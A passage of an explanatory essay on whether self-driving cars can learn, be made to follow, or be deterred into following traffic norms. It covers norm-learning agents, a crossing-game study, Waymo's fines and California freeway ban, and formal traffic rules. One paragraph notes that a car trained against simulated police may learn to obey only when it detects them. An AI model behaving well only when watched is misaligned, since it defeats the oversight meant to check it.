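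Under the silly rule, every punishment for eating a harmless berry was a waste. Having two taboos raised the group's total score only in the middle stages of training. This advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently. So the experiment gives a reason to include some harmless rules while agents are learning to enforce norms, but much less reason to keep them afterwards.

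Köster and colleagues' set-up also leaves out the two hardest parts of the human problem. First, the environment supplied the rules and marked the offenders, as if every driver who cut in turned bright red. Second, agents earned 15 points for punishing with the beam, so any selfish agent would learn to use it. Fehr and Gächter's players, by contrast, lost money each time they punished somebody. Köster and colleagues compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and private individuals enforced them.

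*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) removed the lawspeaker. Each agent can see every act of punishment in the group, and part of its network, a classifier, learns from these acts to label behaviour as approved or disapproved. Each agent also has a built-in motivation to punish what the group punishes. Groups of these agents developed norms that nobody had specified. The method suits agents with different owners because the agents do not have to share their rewards or policies.

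Agents designed to value punishing in line with the group will do so even at a loss to themselves, much as an angry person does. However, the classifier learns which behaviour the group punishes, whether or not that behaviour is harmful. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore treat whether a norm emerges and whether it benefits the group as separate questions. On a road where drivers honk at anyone who stops to let a car out, agents like theirs could learn to treat this courtesy as an offence and honk at it too.

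### What 3,456 crossings had in common

Researchers can try to extract norms from people instead of letting agents develop their own. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, recorded 96 people playing a crossing game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that met at right angles. Players could only speed up or slow down, and a typical encounter lasted about six seconds.

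Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed, up to a total of 50. The first to cross received another 50. A collision left the vehicle with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. The pair could therefore earn at most 150 points together, if one player crossed first and neither changed speed. Players did not know whom they were facing, and some of their opponents were simple computer programs. Yang and colleagues analysed only the 3,456 encounters between two people.

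They sorted these encounters by the players' combined score and looked for what distinguished the good ones. They found three principles.

The first is outcome predictability. A neural network used the most recent second of movement to estimate the probability of three outcomes: the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first, or they collide. Yang and colleagues measured the uncertainty of this forecast by its entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. The uncertainty disappeared early in good encounters but lasted almost to the end in collisions.

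The second is value alignment. Yang and colleagues calculated each player's social value orientation, expressed as an angle, from moment to moment. In good encounters, one player pressed on while the other yielded, and their angles added up to about 90°. The sum was lower when both raced and higher when both held back. Because the angles are calculated from the players' speeds and distances, they describe how a player moves, not how much she cares about the other. The sum is also ambiguous, because two players at 45° each add up to 90° even though neither has taken the lead.

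The third principle, advantage awareness, is that the player who starts closer or faster tends to go first. When the starting positions were even, the vehicle went first more often, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its smaller penalty for a collision.

They then tested five fast, lightweight language models. At 6,924 moments from the recordings, a model took over from one of the players for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued. A network trained on the human games estimated how likely the model was to collide or to get through first. The table compares the models with people in the same positions, first when the models had only a description of the game, and then when their instructions also included the three principles.

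| Model | Description of the game only | With the three principles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Higher collision risk, no more likely to go first | Lower collision risk, as likely to go first |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Higher collision risk, no more likely to go first | Lower collision risk, as likely to go first |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Higher collision risk, no more likely to go first | Lower collision risk, as likely to go first |
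| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Higher collision risk, more likely to go first | Same collision risk, more likely to go first |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Lower collision risk, less likely to go first | Lower collision risk, with the smallest loss of first place of any instructions tried |

Two other instructions worked less well. Telling the models to predict the other player's next move before acting made hardly any difference. Telling them to fear a collision more than they wanted to cross made them safe but too cautious.

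The models were too slow to play against people live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each set of instructions. Another 24 people played against these networks without knowing it. When a person played against the network that copied DeepSeek's decisions under the three principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the baseline network and 43% higher than the average for two people.

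Most of that gain went to the human player. The network scored 24% more than people had scored against one another, and its human partners averaged 68 points. These figures imply that people averaged about 42 points when playing one another and the network averaged about 52, so its partners gained around 26 points and the network around 10. By this measure the network was more generous than a person, although it was instructed to maximise its own score.

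The 43% is less impressive as a comparison with human drivers. A pair loses 250 points in a collision, so a few collisions lower the average a lot. If pairs earned 120 points whenever they avoided a collision, and collided one time in ten, their average would be 83. The drop from 120 to 83 is almost exactly the difference between the network's result and the human one. People can take such risks in a game where nobody gets hurt, but they could not collide at anything like that rate on a real street. Yang and colleagues also paid participants by their final ranking, which gave them a reason to keep other people's scores down.

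The three principles led to a score only 12% higher than that of the network trained on fearful instructions, so that network must have outscored human pairs by about 28%. A stronger fear of collisions alone could therefore achieve most of the improvement over people.

The principles seem more valuable when two identical agents meet. An instruction to break a deadlock by speeding up is dangerous if both agents follow it at the same time. When Yang and colleagues had copies of the same network play each other, copies without advantage awareness scored poorly, and adding it raised their scores markedly. Advantage awareness gave the copies different roles, as the slope rule does for two cars from the same fleet.

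Advantage awareness is also the most questionable of the three as a norm for real streets. Under the instructions, the vehicle could be more assertive because a collision would harm it less, and the pedestrian was to be conservative because a collision would harm her more. In many countries, the law gives pedestrians priority at crosswalks because they are more vulnerable. Drivers and pedestrians may well follow advantage awareness anyway, and a car that learned it from them would learn to take advantage of pedestrians' fear.

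Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can't recover these norms by imitating people or by maximizing points. Networks that copied human players did worse than the one with the principles. A network that copied only the best encounters did worse than those also trained on bad ones, apparently because its examples never showed anyone recovering from a poor start. An agent trained only on its own score settled at an estimated collision risk of about 15%, compared with 5% for one whose reward also included the principles. This evidence about rewards is weaker than the evidence about imitation, because each agent had just 256,000 decisions of practice. Apple's self-play drivers learned to merge reliably with no social terms in their reward, but only after far more practice.

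These principles also lack part of what makes something a social norm, because the players could not thank or scold one another and did not know whom they had met. Yang and colleagues found regularities in how people coordinate, which a car can use to make itself more predictable. They did not find out what people would disapprove of or how a car should respond to disapproval.

### What a horn can change

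Köster's agents kept learning as they played, so losing 35 points when another player shot them with a beam changed what they did later. If someone froze an agent's policy and moved the agent to a field where the taboo covered a different berry, it would keep eating that berry and losing 35 points each time it was shot, unless its training had prepared it for rule changes. A car between software updates is in the same position when other drivers honk at it.

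A horn can still affect such a car in two ways. First, the car may have learned a response to honking, if its training included drivers who honked and its network can hear them. For example, it might back up when the car opposite sounds its horn, because drivers who honked in simulation never gave way. The horn doesn't change the car's policy, which already included this response. It works as a message about what the other driver will do, and any penalty it imposes is irrelevant. The message matters among people too. *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment increases cooperation when combined with a signal about the norm.

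The company can also record when other drivers honk at its cars, train a classifier to predict such disapproval, as Vinitsky's agents do, and penalise the predicted disapproval in the next round of training. One angry driver could then help change how thousands of cars behave, which is far more influence than she has over another person.

But honking is poor training data, because the drivers a courteous car holds up may honk, while the one it helps may only wave. A company that counts only honks will train its cars to be less courteous. People may also object to behaviour just because it is unusual. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that much human enforcement comes from a simple reaction in which familiar behaviour makes observers feel good and friendly, and unfamiliar behaviour makes them feel bad and less friendly. If so, local drivers would often honk at a self-driving car for keeping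 exactly to a rule they ignore, even though the car had done nothing wrong.

The delay between updates causes another problem. Norms change, and *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines that cannot discard an old norm quickly may help keep it alive. This applies especially to a large fleet, because if a third of the cars on a street still follow last year's custom, human drivers must keep allowing for it.

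A fixed policy also undermines a common way of telling why someone follows a norm. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who comply to avoid punishment from those who find compliance rewarding in itself, and proposes measuring the difference by how much compliance depends on outside rewards. A frozen agent that avoids the poisonous berry will do so whether or not other agents are around to punish it. By this measure its motive looks entirely intrinsic, even though it learned to avoid the berry only because other agents used to shoot it for eating one.

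### Should cars punish people?

Sanctions between two cars of the same fleet make little sense, because the company can change the software of both. They could be useful between fleets, or between self-driving cars and people, where nobody controls both sides. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes enforcing norms among artificial agents either by having a controller block forbidden actions or by applying rewards and penalties. A controller can hardly block a human driver's actions, which leaves penalties. A self-driving car can penalize a driver on the spot by sounding its horn or getting in the way.

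A car loses little by honking, but other sanctions can take time. A car that closes the gap ahead to keep out a queue-jumper, or sits still to block someone who has barged into a narrow road, delays its own passengers for the benefit of later traffic. Every company would therefore prefer other companies' cars to do this. A metanorm among fleets, under which cars also punish one another for being too lenient, could in principle solve the problem, but it would make the street noisier and slower for everyone.

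The risk of punishing wrongly is a stronger objection. In the berry field, the group lost 55 points when an agent hit an innocent player and 20 when it hit a guilty one, and a reliable mark showed the agents who was guilty. A car has to judge from its sensors whether the driver who cut in was rude, had not seen it, or was making room for an ambulance. Sisask and colleagues could not find a general way for a program to decide even whether a car had yielded. A fleet with a faulty rule also repeats its mistake at every similar junction, unlike a person who honks wrongly once.

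People might not accept the correction even when they deserved it. In the Swedish questionnaire, drivers who were more irritated by others also reported more aggressive acts, so a machine that scolds people could make some of them drive worse. Blocking is riskier than scolding because it deliberately puts a vehicle in the path of someone who has just shown impatience. It also delays cyclists, buses and anyone else behind, none of whom broke the rule.

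A short horn to warn of danger is easier to defend, because it helps the other driver avoid a crash and doesn't require a judgement about blame. In other cases, a car could record the offence and let a person decide how to respond. This would lose the speed that makes a horn effective, but it wouldn't burden the passengers, and an innocent driver would have somebody to complain to.

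## Can fines and liability deter a machine, or only its maker?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn. The department said it could not issue a ticket because there was no human driver (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*). The police told Waymo about the mistake so that the company could correct its software, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026).

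Even if the law had allowed a ticket, it is unclear whom it would have deterred, since the car could not pay it and the people who could pay had not been driving.

### The deterrence condition

A penalty deters an offence when a simple condition holds, on which the economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime in 1968:

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from the offence

Suppose a driver saves 3 seconds by forcing her way through a narrow place, and values her time at $30 an hour. She gains 2.5 cents, so a $200 fine deters her if she thinks the police catch more than one such driver in 8,000. On a lane with no patrols or cameras, the chance of being caught may be even lower than that.

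Deterrence assumes an offender who expects to bear the penalty and would rather not. A self-driving car owns nothing, so somebody else pays its fines. A court could have the car locked up or crushed, but the car has no reason to avoid this unless its training rewarded staying in service. The chance of getting caught doesn't matter to it either. A person slows down when she sees a patrol car because she fears a fine, but a self-driving car can detect the patrol car without changing its speed.

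A self-driving car's rewards ended with training, so it gains nothing by breaking a rule, and a ticket cannot change how it drives. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that one Waymo drove around San Francisco in November 2026 with a parking ticket still on its windscreen.

Engineers could write the fine into the reward function. Suppose that pushing through earns 3 points in simulation, and that simulated police catch one car in 100 and deduct 400 points. The average penalty is 4 points, so training favours waiting. But if the car can detect the simulated police, it may learn to wait only when they are there. Unlike real police, engineers can penalise every violation that the simulator recognises, and then any deduction above 3 points is enough. Recognising violations is the hard part, as the Tartu experiment showed with failures to yield.

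People at the company decide whether the car loses points for a violation, so the law can affect the car's behaviour only by giving them a reason to deduct those points.

### Could a court punish the machine itself?

An old complaint about companies is that they have no soul to damn and no body to kick. In *A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn*, Peter Asaro (2012) points out that a robot does have a body, but he doubts that physically punishing it would achieve much. Prison and physical punishment work on people because people want to be free and fear pain and death, and a robot need not have such desires or fears. Deterrence also requires an agent to recognize that its own choice resembles one for which someone else suffered. A court might order a dangerous robot destroyed, but Asaro compares this to killing an animal that has attacked someone, which prevents further harm but isn't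 punishment in the usual sense.

Destroying one robot in a fleet may not even prevent further harm. If someone had crushed the San Bruno taxi, every other Waymo with the same software would have been just as likely to make that U-turn. The software version is the equivalent of the dangerous animal, and only the company or a regulator can take it off the road.

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, are more open to punishing AI systems themselves. They argue that criminal law could in principle allow this, since courts already convict companies by attributing to them what their employees knew and intended. A conviction could express society's condemnation of the harm and deter developers and owners, who would lose a valuable machine. It would matter most where an AI system caused serious harm but no person had committed a crime.

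Abbott and Sarch also consider several objections to punishing machines. A machine seems to lack the mental states that guilt requires, its offence may be the wrongdoing of the people behind it, and punishing it may hurt innocent owners and users. They conclude that smaller changes to the law on people and companies would be better, such as making a particular person responsible for a system in advance.

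The deterrent benefit they describe depends entirely on people who would mind losing the machine. Fining those people could achieve the same thing without putting the machine on trial. In California there is also little doubt about whom to fine, because under the regulations of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a company may not deploy driverless cars until the DMV has approved its permit. Gregory Keating, a law professor quoted in GeekWeek's *Zmiana przepisów. Co się dzieje, gdy samochody autonomiczne łamią prawo?* (2026), thinks the cars are in theory licensed drivers and should be treated like any other. But he adds that in practice whoever owns and operates them has to bear the penalty.

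### Making the company pay

Bryan Casey's *Amoral Machines* (2017) starts from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what it may do to him. Casey expects profit-seeking companies to design robots in much the same spirit, by weighing what each design is likely to cost them in court rather than by settling moral dilemmas. Lawmakers can therefore influence how robots behave by changing what companies have to pay for, even though the robots themselves don't fear penalties.

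Liability covers only the harms for which courts award compensation. A driver who waits 8 extra seconds at a side road because no robotaxi lets him out cannot sue. Where compensation depends on lost earnings, injuring a well-paid person also costs more, so a company that cared only about its legal bills would have reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich districts. Casey's prediction may also be too bleak, because some engineers and managers have a conscience, and a company can lose customers over behaviour that is legal.

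Lemley and Casey's *Remedies for Robots* (2019) considers what courts can do after a robot has caused harm. People obey the law partly from shame and a fear of prison that may be out of proportion to the risk. Robots respond to a penalty only if someone has included it in their calculations, so if a court sets damages too low, a robot has no conscience to restrain it. Court orders to stop a behavior are also difficult, because someone must translate them into code, and changing a trained network may have unexpected effects. Lemley and Casey discuss shutting robots down as a last resort and suggest relying less on proof of fault. They also see a problem with punishing designers who may have done nothing wrong.

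That objection is stronger against punishment than against compensation. A company that profits from its cars can reasonably pay for the damage they do even if its engineers were careful, and having to pay gives it a reason to look for improvements that a court would not have thought to demand.

But making the company pay for everything could make other people careless. *Liability design for autonomous vehicles and human-driven vehicles* (Xuan Di, Xu Chen and Eric Talley, 2020) models a lawmaker who sets the liability rule, a manufacturer that decides how safe to make its cars, and human drivers who decide how much care to take. In the simulations, human drivers may take less care when self-driving cars make the roads safer, and the liability rule affects how serious this problem becomes. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Steven Shavell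 proposes holding owners liable regardless of fault but having them pay the damages to the state. Potential victims would still have a reason to avoid a crash, because they would not receive the money. They would have to rely on insurance if they were hurt, which may be hard to justify to a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi.

### One fleet, one set of habits

Besides being wealthier than a driver, a company can correct a fault across its whole fleet. When one driver learns to look out for chains across driveways, other drivers don't learn it too. Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers in at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, the company released a software update in November 2024 and had installed it in all 1,212 affected cars by late December.

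This makes a correction cheaper per car as the fleet grows. Suppose a parking mistake costs a company $690 per car per year in fines, and its engineers could eliminate it for $1 million. The savings would take more than 14 years to cover that expense with 100 cars, about 14 months with 1,200, and less than a month with 20,000. Waymo reportedly plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, so even modest fines could become worth avoiding.

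Even small fines can matter to a rich company, because a company that wants to maximise its profit will correct any mistake that costs more to leave alone than to fix. They are less likely to matter if engineers are scarce, because engineers will work first on whatever matters most to the business and may never get to a mistake that costs a few hundred dollars per car. The company will also prefer to pay the fines if stopping illegally at the door pleases passengers enough to bring in more than $690 a year.

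Cars that run identical software all repeat the same error. In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 parking citations were for stopping in tow-away zones. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* treats this as a fault in the system rather than separate lapses.

Repetition does make the error easier to discover. If the police notice one illegal turn in 1,000, a driver who makes 20 a year has about a 2% chance of getting caught. A fleet that makes 10,000 will almost certainly get caught at least once, and a single case can reveal what all its cars do. If the regulator only fines each turn it detects, the average fine per turn is still the same for the fleet as for the driver. But if it can penalize the pattern by restricting the whole fleet once it has identified the problem, the company is almost certain to face a large loss, even where there are few police.

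### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make an offence more common. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at these centres roughly doubled. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

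Parents seem to have regarded a teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy cheaply. Guilt had presumably deterred them more than the fine did. A fine of 500 shekels would surely have made most parents arrive on time, so the study does not show that fines never work.

A robotaxi feels no guilt that a fine could displace, though the people who write its software may. For a company, a fine that costs less than the convenience it buys is an ordinary business expense.

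Waymo's parking record in San Francisco is the closest thing to a real-world test of whether fines can deter a machine or only its maker. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports 4,178 tickets in 2025 and 4,131 from January to mid-July 2026, based on city transport data obtained by a local news site. These 8,309 tickets cost $957,008, or about $115 each. For comparison with human drivers, heise online's *Waymo* reports that the city issued 1.2 million tickets in 2024, worth almost $119 million, and Herger's *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (2026) reports that nearly 500,000 vehicles are registered there.

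| | Tickets | Vehicles | Tickets per vehicle per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2024 | 589 | about 300 | about 2 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 4,178 | more than 800 | about 5 |
| Waymo, January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | more than 1,200 | about 6 |
| All vehicles, 2024 | 1.2 million | nearly 500,000 | about 2.4 |

These rates are rough. The two later Waymo fleet figures cover the whole Bay Area, including cars that seldom enter the city, while many of the city's tickets go to visitors whose cars are registered elsewhere. Robotaxis also stop for passengers all day, whereas most private cars stay parked for hours. Counting tickets per mile would not correct for this difference, and the available mileage figure, the California State Assembly's total of 61.5 million Waymo miles since 2023, covers the whole state. The fairest comparison would be with human taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but the city's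 total does not count their tickets separately. Those drivers can also move off when they see a parking officer coming, so they may escape tickets that an empty robotaxi gets.

It is clearer that the fines have not brought the rate down. Each car gets about six tickets a year, which costs Waymo roughly $2 a day per car. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University: "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo." Waymo told reporters that it pays "like any other driver", works with the city's programme for fleets and keeps trying to improve.

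The company attributes most of the tickets to drop-offs, The Washington Times (2025) reports. A car will pull into a restricted zone if the only alternatives are a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Herger blames the city, which he thinks provides far too little legal space to stop. Both explanations fit the way the tickets cluster. Three locations account for 1,234 of them, or 15%, and one address near Fisherman's Wharf accounts for 577.

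But the explanations are also consistent with Waymo treating the fine as a price. Stopping illegally because the legal place is too far away puts the passenger's convenience ahead of the interests of whoever needs the space, and Waymo could stop doing this at those three locations without better technology. A higher fine would probably make it do so. Passengers would then walk further or cars would circle the block, and whether that is an improvement depends on how many buses and cyclists the stopped cars were holding up.

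### Notices that carry no fine

Since 1 July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car commit a moving violation have been able to issue its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead of a fine. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, a DMV spokesman explained that ordinary citations count against a driver's licence, so a car without a driver needed another mechanism. He said notices go to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

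The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are kept or hands it to an employee who comes to the scene. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the incident as a danger to others, and can lose its permit if it fails to do so. The DMV then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the manufacturer must correct. If the manufacturer cannot correct the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit.

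The statute attaches no fine to these notices, though news reports often call them tickets. According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute what happened.

So the notice deters only through what it may lead to. Suppose a restriction would cost a company $10 million, and each notice raises the chance of one by 1 in 10,000. The company should then treat every notice as a loss of $1,000, which is more than most traffic fines. If it thinks the DMV will never act, a notice means only some paperwork. In Speedway Media's article, Koopman similarly calls a fine of several hundred dollars trivial for a large technology company, but thinks a record of violations gives the DMV leverage to act on patterns. Phil Ting, the legislator behind the law, also presented the notices as a source of safety data,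 according to Land Line.

In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, the engineering professor Ahmed Banafa predicts that California's rules will force companies to do better, while State Senator Dave Cortese doubts that they will make a dramatic difference in the short term. There seems to be no public count of the notices issued since July, so nobody outside the DMV and the companies can check either prediction. Publishing the number of notices by company and type of violation would let passengers and journalists put some pressure on the companies too.

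### Off the freeway

The DMV showed in November 2026 that it was willing to restrict a permit. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier. In April and May 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix missed signs for closed ramps and drove into freeway construction zones, and seven more entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area. According to the recall notice, as described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

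Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It resumed freeway service on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that the company had updated the software that recognises such scenes and plans routes.

The updates did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars run a traffic break by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways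 After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. The published reasons refer to these incidents, not to any accumulation of notices, so it is unclear whether the new system played a part.

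Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day, although the DMV has no authority there. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Waymo stressed that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and it called them largely isolated. That description is hard to reconcile with its recall filing, which lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

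The order was still in force at the end of November 2026. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, its whole driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes, and its cars carry no passengers on freeways until it has one. To get the order lifted, Waymo must convince the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

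### What each penalty can reach

| Penalty | What triggers it | What the company loses | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | An officer finds a car stopped illegally | About $115 | Tickets per car have risen |
| Notice of noncompliance | An officer sees a moving violation | Nothing directly, but its permit may be at risk | No public count |
| Permit limit | The DMV finds a danger or an uncorrected fault | Part of its business | Freeway rides stopped at once |
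| Civil liability | Someone suffers harm and makes a claim | Compensation and legal costs | Little bearing on incidents without injury or damage |

The permit limit cost Waymo more than any fine. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman calls it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and says that losing quick airport trips takes away a large part of the business Waymo could win. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that freeways also affect the length and price of other rides. Waymo may therefore lose customers to Uber and Lyft while the order lasts.

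But the order's immediate success came from taking the cars away from the places where they were making mistakes, as suspending a licence does with a dangerous driver, and not from deterrence. Waymo's cars had still driven into construction zones even though the company already had strong reasons to keep them out, including the risk of killing a worker, the bad publicity in May and the loss of freeway service for more than two months. Diplomats in New York almost stopped parking illegally once the city could take their plates, because they already knew how to park legally. Waymo's engineers evidently did not yet know how to make the cars recognise every closure, and no penalty can deter a mistake that the offender is unable to avoid. It can only make the company put more effort into learning how, or keep the cars off the freeway until it has.

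This distinction suggests different remedies for the two records. Stopping in a tour-bus bay is largely a choice about whose convenience matters, so a higher fine should change it. Driving into a construction zone is mainly a failure of ability. A permit limit suits it better because it prevents harm while the company works on the fault.

But a permit limit may be too broad. Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per million miles was falling. If its cars are also safer than human drivers on open freeways, the order will put passengers who switch to human drivers at greater risk. The overall figures don't settle whether they are, since Waymo has carried the public on freeways for only part of a year. The DMV could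 have used its new powers to set a narrower limit, such as a lower speed or a ban on particular stretches, but construction zones move, so a car that cannot recognise them may meet one anywhere.

Civil liability played little part in these incidents. Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée when a Waymo sped through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that he thought they were going to die. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each. In a crash on 8 May, a Waymo stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand, but when other vehicles hid the officer from view, it moved off and hit another vehicle. Somebody could claim for that damage. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, nearly six months after the crash, and filed a recall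 on 19 November. It is not known whether the prospect of a claim affected the timing.

Most failures to yield resemble Slade's ride more than the crash, because they frighten or delay somebody without causing damage that a court would measure. Lawmakers have begun to penalize one serious kind of delay. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* describes a law under which companies will face local penalties from July 2028 if their cars obstruct ambulances or fire engines for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. If a car moves after 29 minutes, its company will owe nothing under that provision, although a patient may not be able to wait that long. For shorter obstructions, officials can order a company to clear its cars from an emergency area within two minutes, and a company that disobeys risks losing its permit.

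## Can obedience to traffic law be built into the software?

Traffic law needs penalties because human drivers can choose to break it. The designer of a self-driving car can try to remove that choice by writing software that rejects every illegal manoeuvre before the car makes it. Such a car would obey the law even on an empty road with no police nearby.

To build obedience to traffic law into software, engineers need the law in a form that a program can check. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe traffic rules as too fuzzy and poorly defined for machines to follow as they stand. An instructor can tell a learner to overtake only when it is safe, but a program needs that rule stated in distances, speeds and times.

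### Traffic rules as formulas

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order in which things happen. It adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The duty to stop at a stop sign might look like this, where the arrow means "if … then":

always (at the stop line → not in the junction until stopped)

A program can test a drive against this formula. At each moment it records whether the car is at the line, is in the junction and has stopped. If the car enters the junction before it has stopped, the program reports a violation. A car that rolls through at walking pace fails, even if the road is empty. Engineers can run this test on recorded drives, or have the car's planning program discard any path that would fail it.

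Esterle and colleagues wrote a set of rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not their duration. If a formula requires a car in the oncoming lane to leave it "eventually", a car that stays there for an hour and then moves back has obeyed. *TR2MTL* (2024) therefore uses metric temporal logic, in which the formula can require the car to leave within 10 seconds. It also uses a language model to do much of the work of translating traffic rules into logic, which researchers had mostly done by hand.

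Two traffic rules that look sensible separately may be impossible to obey together. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes a way to find such conflicts before a car encounters them. The method turns each rule into a diagram and then into a timed automaton, which is a set of states with clocks that control when the car may move from one state to another. A program can then run several automata together and look for situations in which the rules conflict.

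A traffic rule written as a formula works only if the car feeds it correct facts. A car can measure its own speed well, so it can reliably detect whether it has stopped. But its cameras and software can make mistakes about whether the yellow vehicle ahead is a school bus with its red lights flashing, and the car may then break the law while its own records show that it complied.

### Passing a stopped truck

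If a self-driving car's software treats every traffic rule as absolute, the car may have to wait behind a truck stopped in a lane with a solid line on its left for as long as the truck stays there. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method for such cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They used it on the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving car company.

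In a rulebook, each rule assigns a path a score for how badly the path breaks it, and zero means full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above it. The designer then ranks the rules. To compare two paths, the software finds the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ and picks the path with the lower score. No path is forbidden outright, so the car always has a least bad option.

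Censi and colleagues work through a blocked lane with four possible paths. The table applies their scores to the truck.

| Path | Still blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the truck | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| Cross the line slightly | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| Cross the line by a wide margin | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

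Suppose the designer ranks getting past the truck first, then staying within the line, then keeping distance from the truck, and finally keeping the path short. Staying put is ruled out because it leaves the car blocked. Of the other three options, only squeezing past keeps the car within the line, so the car squeezes past. If distance from the truck ranks above staying within the line, the car crosses the line slightly, because the wider path scores the same on the other priorities but is longer.

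Now suppose the truck fills the lane, so the car cannot get past without crossing the line. If staying on its side of the line ranks above getting past, the car waits indefinitely. If getting past ranks higher, the car crosses even when the truck has only paused at a red light. Making the blockage score more precise, for example by counting seconds of delay, doesn't help, because under a strict ranking one second of delay would then outweigh any amount of driving on the wrong side. The designer could count the truck as a blockage only after it has stood still for, say, 30 seconds, but would need some basis for choosing that number.

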